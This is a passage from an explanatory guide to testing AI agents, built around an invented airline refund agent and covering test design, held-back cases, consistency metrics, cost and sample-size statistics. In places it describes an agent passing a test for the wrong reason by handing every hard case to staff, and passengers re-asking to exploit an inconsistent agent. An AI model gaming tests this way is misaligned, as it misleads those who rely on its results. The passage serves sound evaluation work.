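Most of the cases can come from the airline's logs, ideally from a whole year, because summer requests alone would not cover disruption from snowstorms. The airline removes names and card numbers but leaves in the spelling mistakes and the complaints about lost luggage. Searching the logs for "refund" would miss passengers who ask for their money back in other words, so someone also has to read a random sample of all messages. The logs contain few examples of rare problems and none of problems that only a new agent would cause, so experts have to write those cases.

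If the airline drew 200 requests at random, a kind of request that makes up 2% of the total would appear about four times. Four examples are too few to learn much from, and that kind of request may be the one that loses the most money. So the airline sorts requests by type and risk, and takes more of the rare, costly ones. The table shows one way to do this, with invented results for an agent.

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Test cases | Cases passed |
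|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cancelled the flight | 30% | 40 | 38 |
| Passenger cancels a refundable ticket | 25% | 30 | 27 |
| Passenger cancels a non-refundable ticket | 35% | 40 | 38 |
| Part-used ticket or split payment | 8% | 30 | 24 |
| Rare and costly (repeat claims, other people's cards, group bookings) | 2% | 60 | 36 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 163 |

The agent passed 163 of 200 cases, or 81.5%. This figure doesn't estimate how often the agent will succeed with real passengers, because the airline chose far more hard cases than passengers will send. To estimate that, the airline multiplies the pass rate for each kind by its share of real requests, and adds up the results:

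0.30 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 0.92

So the agent would handle about 92% of real requests correctly, provided the test cases of each kind are typical of that kind. If the test cases all came from past disputes, the true figure would probably be higher.

The airline needs the result for each kind of request as well as the overall 92%, because the rare group can cause most of the losses. Suppose a mistake costs $2,000 on average in the rare group and $100 elsewhere. Among 1,000 real requests, 20 belong to the rare group, and the agent gets eight of them wrong, which costs $16,000. It makes about 74 mistakes on the other 980, which cost around $7,400. The rare group therefore causes about two thirds of the losses, although it makes up only one request in fifty.

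### One case in full

The case below belongs to the rare and costly group.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | A passenger writes that the airline cancelled her flight home, that she wants her $640 back, and that her card was stolen, so the money should go to her husband's. She gives her booking code if asked. If the agent refuses to use the other card, she asks once more and then accepts. |
| Records | A non-refundable return ticket, for which she paid $640 with one card. She took the outbound flight ($280). The airline cancelled the return flight ($360). It has made no earlier refund. |
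| Policy | When the airline cancels a flight, it refunds the unused part of any ticket. Refunds go only to the card that paid. If the passenger can no longer use that card, staff check her identity and arrange a bank transfer. |
| Permitted actions | Look up bookings and flights, read the policy, pay up to $500 to the card that paid, open a case for staff. |
| Expected final state | No payment. One open staff case with the booking code, the amount of $360 and the reason. No other changes. |
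| Pass rule | The final state matches. The agent looked up both flights before it stated an amount. It told the passenger that she is owed $360, why she isn't owed $640, and that staff will arrange the transfer. A payment to the husband's card also counts as an unacceptable outcome. |

A program can check the final state and the look-ups, while a person or a model grader has to judge the explanation. The expert who writes the case should also record which paragraph of the policy supports the answer, so that the airline can find every affected case when it changes that paragraph.

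An agent could pass this case for the wrong reason, by handing every difficult passenger to staff. The airline can catch this with a second case that differs only in that the passenger still has her card and wants the money on it. The correct result is then a payment of $360.

### Invented cases

The twin is a synthetic case, meaning someone made it up. Synthetic cases are useful for testing situations that rarely appear in the logs, such as a fare that goes on sale next month, and for changing one fact at a time to see whether the agent notices. A language model can also rewrite a request in another language or a ruder tone within seconds.

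Invented passengers may be easier for an agent to handle than real ones, because models tend to write tidy messages that include all the relevant facts. If the same model writes the cases and runs the agent, the cases may omit exactly the situations that it misinterprets. A large set of cases may also test very little, since 50 rewordings of one dispute test the same rule and give little information about other disputes. A set of invented cases also does not show how often a problem occurs, because whoever wrote it chose the proportions.

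The airline can reduce these problems by labelling synthetic cases and reporting their results separately. It should also have an expert approve each answer, since a model that misreads a fare rule will put the mistake in the answer key. When the airline has real and synthetic cases of the same kind, it can compare their pass rates. If the agent passes 98% of the synthetic cancellations and 85% of the real ones, the synthetic ones are too easy.

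### The pass mark

A natural baseline is the performance of the staff who handle refunds now. The airline gives some of them the same cases and tools as the agent, and marks their work by the same rules. It can't use past decisions from the logs as the right answers, because staff would then score 100% by definition, and an agent that corrected one of their mistakes would lose a point.

Suppose the staff's results come to 94% when weighted by real requests, and they pass 80% of the rare and costly cases. The airline might set three acceptance criteria:

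- The agent matches the staff's 94% overall.
- It matches their 80% in the rare group.
- It produces none of the unacceptable outcomes in any run.

An agent must meet the third criterion before release, but meeting it doesn't prove that such outcomes will never occur. An agent that makes the mistake once in every thousand cases can still get through 200 cases without making it.

Human performance isn't always the right level. If a clerk misunderstands a rule, a colleague will notice after a few mistakes, but an agent can repeat the mistake all night. That is a reason to be stricter with the agent. But if passengers currently wait nine days for an answer, the airline might reasonably accept slightly more small errors in exchange for answering immediately. Someone senior has to choose the level and put it in writing before the results come in.

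The agent in the table fails the first two criteria, with 92% and 60%. The airline could still use it for ordinary requests and send all requests in the rare group to staff. The right result for the 60 test cases in that group would then be a handover, and the airline would have to run them again, because the agent may not recognise which requests belong to the group.

### Trying the test out and keeping part of it back

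Before writing all 200 cases, the airline should pilot about 20. Two experts independently write down the expected result for each one. If they disagree about a case, either someone has made a mistake or the fare rules are unclear. If the rules are unclear, the airline needs to clarify them before it can expect an agent to follow them.

The airline can also check the test by running agents whose results are predictable. An agent that does nothing should fail every case. If passing depended only on payments, it would pass all 40 cases in which a passenger cancels a non-refundable ticket, and score at least 20% on the whole test. A weak, old model should do worse than a strong one. The airline then reads every failure and a sample of the passes to check that the agent deserved them. It should also check that its test copy of the booking system behaves like the real one. Lu and colleagues found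 the software around production agents difficult to reproduce, and an agent tested only with instant payments may pay twice when the real system takes a minute to confirm.

Revising the test is necessary, but it is also an easy way to raise a score without improving the agent. A sensible rule is to change an expected result only when experts agree it was wrong, and to have them decide without knowing which version of the agent would benefit. After any change, the airline has to rerun the old version of the agent too, so that it can compare the old and new versions' scores.

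Developers who see the same cases every week will gradually fit the agent to them, even if they try not to. So the airline holds back 30% of each kind, 60 cases in all, and gives the developers the other 140. Someone outside the team keeps the 60 and runs them only before a release decision. The developers learn the pass rates but don't see the cases. If the agent passes 95% of the developers' cases but only 75% of the held-back ones, much of the apparent progress probably came from fitting the agent to the cases the developers had seen. With so few cases, a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

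Twins, rewordings and requests from the same storm should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the developers have in effect seen the held-back case. If a developer can't repair the agent without reading a held-back case it failed, that case joins the 140 and an expert writes a replacement.

### Is a custom test worth the trouble?

Critics can reasonably object that custom tests are expensive, cover very little, and are easy to skew towards the result management wants.

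The cost of building a test depends heavily on the work. AlphaEval's month with each company produced an average of about 13 tasks, but each would take a professional about 26 hours. If a refund expert needs 45 minutes to write a case and a colleague needs 15 minutes to check it, 200 cases take 200 hours. At $60 an hour that is $12,000, roughly half of what the agent's mistakes would cost per 1,000 requests in the invented example above. A company with 50 refund requests a year should probably have a person approve each one instead.

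The test is narrow mostly by design, since the airline only needs to know about its own refunds. This also means that the results go out of date, because a new type of fare or a change in the law can immediately make part of the test set wrong. A good result for refunds doesn't justify letting the same agent rebook flights.

The most serious problem is that the people who write the test often want the agent to launch, and may bias the test in its favour. They can drop awkward cases as "unrealistic", relax a rule after seeing a failure, or choose the most flattering figure. In the example, the same 200 runs give either 81.5% or 92%. If the airline had set a pass mark of 90% without saying which figure it meant, a manager could have passed or failed the agent by choosing between them.

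Writing down the weights and criteria beforehand removes that choice. The airline can also have the fraud and complaints teams write some of the cases, and it can record each removed case and the reason. Marks, an adviser on governance and risk, suggests four questions to ask before relying on a result: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. The last question is probably the hardest for a team to answer about its own work, so it is a good one to give to an outsider.

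None of this would stop a management determined to launch. Marks also warns that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk, and a 200-case test with a signed criterion could end up serving that purpose. Outsiders look for faults in public benchmarks, but they won't do the same for a private test unless the airline arranges it, for instance by letting an auditor read the cases and rerun a sample.

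## What must be measured besides the share of tasks completed?

An average success rate leaves out much of what an organisation needs to know before it deploys an agent. It doesn't show whether the agent gets the same tasks right each time, whether small changes disrupt its performance, whether anyone can tell which results are wrong, or how much harm those results do. It also doesn't show how much the work costs or how long it takes. Researchers have formulas for most of these qualities but fewer measurements, and one of the most widely repeated figures is commonly misinterpreted.

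### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 90% of test runs. Agent A always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Agent B has a 90% chance on every task. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, two measures bring out the difference:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For both measures, the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

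| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

These are the two extremes. Any agent with an average of 90% has a pass^8 somewhere between 0.43 and 0.90.

If every passenger asks once, both agents make about 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests. But agent A's mistakes may be easier to prevent, because they may all involve partly used tickets and the airline can send those requests to staff. Agent B's mistakes could occur on any request. Passengers can also exploit them by opening a new chat and asking again after agent B rightly refuses. If agent B wrongly pays one time in ten, a passenger who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting the money.

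Consistent mistakes can be expensive too. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. A chatbot that gave every bereaved customer the same wrong answer would be consistent, and the airline might owe money to all of them.

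Testers don't know p, so they estimate these measures from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits pass^k and its estimator to Yao and colleagues' τ-bench paper.

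Current models differ in how consistently they solve the same task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in all five runs (15 against 9). The paper recommends GPT-6 Astra to a user who needs a single attempt to be right. However, a single attempt at a randomly chosen task is slightly more likely to succeed with Claude Opus 5.5, so this advice holds only if the user knows which tasks GPT-6 Astra solves reliably.

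A steady overall score is also no evidence that a model performs consistently on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least stable results on individual tasks in that benchmark, but its total varied the least from run to run because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works well when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They turn these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

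| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often each action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer run |
| | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
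| Robustness | Tool faults, data formats, wording (three metrics) | Accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
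| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity weight of the tasks with a broken rule |

Agent A has an outcome consistency of 1 and agent B has 0.64. An agent that fails every attempt also scores 1, because the metric doesn't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success. The score can also fall as an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.

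To see how the two action metrics differ, suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, reads the policy and pays the refund. On a second run, it reads the policy before looking up the booking. The mix of actions is the same, so the metric that compares the mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the metric that compares the order is about 0.33. An auditor who has to follow the agent's reasoning through many traces might notice the difference, though the passenger won't.

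Robustness is simpler. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when passengers phrase their requests differently, robustness to wording is 0.9.

An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. Take an agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which answers to check, and its Brier score (where 1 is best) is 0.79. Another agent, also right 70% of the time, states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its Brier score is about 0.97, and the airline could send its low-confidence cases to staff.

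Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They exclude safety because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted each task five times.

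The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They also made tools time out or return errors, and changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a model grader searched the trace for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the mistake the airline worries about most.

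Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that outcome consistency stayed low for every model, with a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. Most leading models coped with paraphrases on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse with them on GAIA.

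Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, improved somewhat on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence gave no better results than keeping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline that plans to send doubtful refunds to staff can't assume that the agent's confidence will identify them.

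Nearly all models scored close to 1 on tool faults, but that test looks mild. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in their published procedure the surrounding software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. An error therefore reaches the agent in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). A high score is weak evidence that an agent would cope if the booking system went down for ten minutes.

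Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero wherever they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the ones they tested.

The scoring may also understate progress. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, and outcome consistency can fall when an agent starts to solve tasks it used to fail. Pass^k doesn't fall in that case.

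The newest models in the experiment date from May 2026, and some later gains appear to be mainly in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the root causes of faults, with three attempts per case. Replacing the model Luna with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved on some attempts and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. This result covers one kind of task and one pair of models, so it doesn't overturn the broader finding, but it is evidence against the idea that stronger models bring little improvement in consistency.

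### Is reliability just capability?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. One is that a capable enough model will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. For now, the limits on pass^8 support this reply. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 can range from 0.43 to 0.90, but at 99% it must be between 0.92 and 0.99. An airline whose agent reached 99% would therefore learn much less from measuring consistency, though it would still need to know how serious the remaining failures were.

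The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. One reply is that users can drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. This seems right, but it means the overall score depends on the choice of weights, so two organisations could reasonably rank the same agents differently.

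Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because nobody can list all the tasks and conditions an agent will meet. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more willing to apply the traditional methods if a reliability claim comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

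A refund agent is easier to evaluate than a general assistant. The airline has its fare rules in writing and a year of logged requests, so it can make a claim in the traditional form, for example that the agent makes fewer than five wrong payments per 1,000 requests about tickets bought on the airline's website.

### How bad the mistakes are

Most benchmarks mark a task as passed or failed, so a slightly wrong answer counts the same as a disastrous one. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of the errors. They gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition, in which teams had to write one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets. They generated 20 scripts from the same prompt and compared them with human experts' entries.

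Three scripts didn't run. Eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Five had extreme errors, ranging from about 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations. For comparison, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is considered large. Small conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly, caused these errors.

The study supports the need to measure severity more strongly than it supports the claim that people are more reliable than models. It covers one model, which is about a year old, and the scripts that failed to run suggest that the model had no chance to test and correct its work. The human entries were those that teams chose to submit. Nobody asked the same team to start again 20 times, so the study can't show how much one expert's work varies.

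The largest errors also aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because anyone would notice an estimate that is off by 200 billion standard deviations. The $500 limit stops the refund agent from paying $36,000 for a $360 flight, but not from paying $460. The airline therefore has to measure severity with its safeguards switched on, and count the errors that get past them.

Combining severity and frequency in one number can hide severe violations. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a high-severity violation in 1%. Their grading instructions also place exposure of personal data in a range that mostly counts as medium,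 so one leaked itinerary weighs as much as two minor mistakes, although an airline would probably consider the leak worse. The airline can avoid the problem by reporting the expected financial loss and, separately, how many times each unacceptable outcome occurred.

### Cost and waiting time

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a framework called CLEAR, which stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Latency is the time a user waits, efficacy is the usual success rate, and assurance covers security and compliance with policy. Mehta tested six agent designs on 300 business tasks. Three of them show the range:

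| Design | Success | Cost per task | Average time | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (reviews and retries its own work) | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 s | $6.91 |
| Plan-Execute (plans first, then acts) | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 s | $1.72 |
| Domain-Tuned (smaller model trained for the field) | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 s | $0.38 |

Cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successful tasks, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts. Mehta also proposes cost-normalised accuracy, which is accuracy divided by cost, times 100. That measure is a poor guide for buyers, because an agent that succeeded 35% of the time at ten cents a task would score 350, well above the Domain-Tuned agent's 260.

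Neither measure includes the damage from a failure. Reflexion costs $4.85 more per task than the Domain-Tuned agent and succeeds 3.8 percentage points more often, so it is worth the extra money only if a mistake costs more than about $128 (4.85 ÷ 0.038). In the earlier example, a mistake costs the airline $100 on an ordinary refund and $2,000 on one in the rare and costly group. If the agents' success rates held for both groups, the Domain-Tuned agent would be the better choice for ordinary refunds and Reflexion for the rare group.

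Mehta measures latency as the share of tasks completed within an agreed time, which is three seconds for customer support. This is more informative than an average. If 95 replies take four seconds and five take a minute, the average is under seven seconds, but the five customers who waited a minute have probably given up.

Faster designs can be less accurate. In *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Shu, Das and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compared a single agent with a team of specialist agents directed by a supervisor agent. On 30 simulated travel-planning requests, the team succeeded 90% of the time and the single agent 60%, but the team took an average of 31 seconds to reply, compared with 14 for the single agent.

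CLEAR is more useful as a checklist than as a source of results, because several of Mehta's figures don't fit together:

- The abstract puts the extra cost of optimising for accuracy alone at 4.4 to 10.8 times. In the results, Reflexion costs between 4 and 19 times as much as the three designs that Mehta recommends. The 4.4–10.8 range appears elsewhere in the paper as a finding by Aisera, a software company.
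- The Domain-Tuned agent succeeds on 70.3% of single runs but supposedly manages eight successes in a row on 72.8%. That is impossible on the same tasks, though the second figure comes from a sample of 60, which may explain it. (Mehta calls this measure pass@8 but defines it as consecutive successes, which is closer to pass^8.)
- The abstract describes CLEAR as a better predictor of "production success" than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.41. The correlation is with 15 experts' ratings of how ready the agents were, and nobody deployed them.

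### The 37% figure

Articles for business readers often warn of a 37% gap between agents' performance in the laboratory and in deployment. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* presents it as the central finding of the CLEAR paper. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* attributes it to an analysis by another company, Kili Technology.

Mehta didn't measure this gap. The paper cites it from the report by Shu and colleagues, whose experiments all took place in simulation. The "absolute regression of up to 37%" in that report is the drop in success on 30 software tasks, from 90% to 53%, when a single agent replaced the team of agents. Agents may well do worse in deployment, but a comparison of two designs in the same laboratory test doesn't show how much worse.

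Another well-known figure in Mehta's paper is a fall from 60% success on single runs to 25% on eight in a row. This is a real measurement, but Mehta took it from τ-bench, and *GardenBench* (2026) then credits it to Mehta. The figure describes agents based on GPT-4, which is now very old. If those agents had had a 60% chance of success on every task, their rate of success on all eight runs (pass^8) would have been below 2%, so they must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and usually failed others.

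### Reviewed work and unreviewed work

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person approves. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

Suppose the airline's agent only drafts refund decisions for a clerk to review. The clerk needs six minutes to decide a case without help, two minutes to approve a correct draft, and eight minutes to reject a wrong one and start again. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, the clerk averages 4.4 minutes a case. The agent would save time at any success rate above one in three. Here, average success, cost and speed should count for more than consistency, because the clerk can correct the agent's mistakes even if they vary from day to day.

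This assumes that clerks notice the mistakes. A clerk who has just approved 50 good drafts may stop reading the policy. The airline can measure this by planting wrong drafts among the real ones and counting how many the clerks approve. If they miss many, the agent is in effect acting alone, and the airline should judge it by the stricter standard.

The severity of the agent's mistakes matters much more when it pays refunds itself. CLEAR combines its five scores in a weighted sum, with equal weights by default, and Mehta suggests that a financial company might give 0.4 to reliability and 0.3 to assurance. A good score on one measure could hide an unacceptable outcome in such a sum, as it could with weighted marks for a single refund case. The airline should therefore compare cost, speed and average success only among agents that stay within its limits on severe outcomes. Pass^k also matters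 more, especially for requests that the agent should refuse, because passengers can keep asking.

Many agents will fall between these two arrangements, acting alone on some cases and handing others over to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie consider it reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case over. The airline should also count the handovers, because an agent that hands over every case saves no work, even though it makes no wrong payments.

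Agents with the same success rate can need very different amounts of human checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and a rule determined which answers went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but meeting a reliability target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose on success rate alone could therefore end up with 96 more reviews for every 1,000 cases. Other kinds of work may give different results, and a 76% target would be far too low for refunds.

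## How many test cases are enough, and when is one version better than another?

A few hundred test cases are enough to estimate a pass rate to within about five percentage points and to detect a large improvement. They usually aren't enough to confirm a small one, and they can easily miss a failure that happens once in a thousand requests. The number an organisation needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect, how rare a failure it has to rule out, and how similar the cases are to each other.

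### Sampling error

The airline's 200 cases are a sample of the requests it could have chosen. Another 200, chosen in the same way, would contain slightly more or fewer of the requests that the agent gets wrong, so the score would change even if the agent didn't. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p on n independent cases:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent passes 88% of 200 cases, the standard error is 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 83.5% to 92.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases.

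In the earlier example, the agent scored 92% and the staff scored 94% when results were weighted by real requests. The standard error of the agent's score is about 2.2 points, so the interval runs from about 88% to 96%, and the airline can't tell whether the agent is worse than its staff. But in the rare and costly group the agent passed 36 of 60 cases, which gives an interval from 48% to 72%, clearly below the required 80%. The airline should decide in advance whether the score itself or the lower end of the interval has to reach the pass mark. Requiring the lower end to reach it is safer when the agent pays out money, but a good agent may then fail just because the airline wrote too few cases.

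The formula works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 60 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the agent never fails. *Position* (Bowyer et al., 2025) advises against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, one alternative, gives 94% to 100% here. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for calculating it.

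### The fixed cases and the population behind them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes between two quantities a score can estimate. These are benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions.

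If an agent always gives the same answer to the same request, one run of the 200 cases establishes its benchmark accuracy exactly, at 88%. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because the next 200 requests will be different from those tested.

The airline needs to know both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. A developer who has edited a prompt needs benchmark accuracy to check whether the agent still passes these particular cases. A manager deciding on release needs generalised accuracy, because passengers will send new requests. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the simple standard error gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

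Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple textbook version, the chance p of a correct answer follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method usually assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve. This extra structure can make the estimates more precise, but the intervals may be wrong if the assumption is. For example, the airline's cases might fall into two clumps, easy cancellations and very hard group bookings, with little in between. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than simple averages, and adds that they offer some ways to check them.

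The demonstration used 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The GLMM gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. It also showed that, in GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

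In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, their results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. An airline with two versions of one agent has much less data, so it would probably gain less from a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM).

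### Comparing two versions

Suppose a developer rewords the agent's instructions. The old version passes 168 of the 200 cases (84%) and the new one passes 176 (88%). If the airline treats these as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The improvement is 4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 10.8.

But the two versions faced the same cases, and the airline can compare them case by case:

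| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 162 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 18 |

The new version fixed 14 cases and broke six. If b is the number fixed and c the number broken, the standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(20 − 64 / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points, and the interval narrows to between −0.3 and 8.3.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain why pairing helps. If one candidate scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, last year's questions may simply have been easier. If both sit the same exam, a difference in the questions can't explain the gap. Similarly, a refund case that is hard for the old version tends to be hard for the new one too, so the two scores rise and fall together when the airline picks a different set of cases, and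 much of that variation cancels out in the difference between them. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would have differed on about 48 of the 200 cases, but they differed on only 20. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore calls pairing a "free" gain in precision.

This result still doesn't settle whether the new wording made a difference. If it made none, each of the 20 changed cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 11.5% (p ≈ 0.115). This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's software uses when fewer than 25 cases have changed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A split of 15 to 5, a difference of just one case, would have been significant (p ≈ 0.04).

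The best estimate is still an improvement of 4 points, and the data are compatible with an improvement of 8, so a p-value of 0.115 doesn't mean the two versions are equally good. If the airline only needs to be confident that the new version isn't more than two points worse, the result is good enough, because the lower end of the interval is −0.3. It has to choose that margin before it sees the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses limits fixed in advance, to test whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

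Someone should also read the six broken cases, since a single unacceptable outcome among them would rule out release.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of cases. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the paired difference on a single case (0.0984 in the airline's example). The table assumes that 10% of cases change between versions, as they did there.

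| Real improvement | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 8 points | about 115 |
| 4 points | about 480 |
| 2 points | about 1,950 |

Without pairing, detecting a 4-point improvement would take nearly 1,200 cases for each version. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

Going from 200 cases to 480 would cost the airline about $17,000 at the earlier estimate of $60 a case. That may be worth spending when choosing a supplier for several years, but probably not when testing a small change of wording that the airline can easily undo.

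### Repeated runs

The new wording may not have caused all 20 changes in result, because an agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

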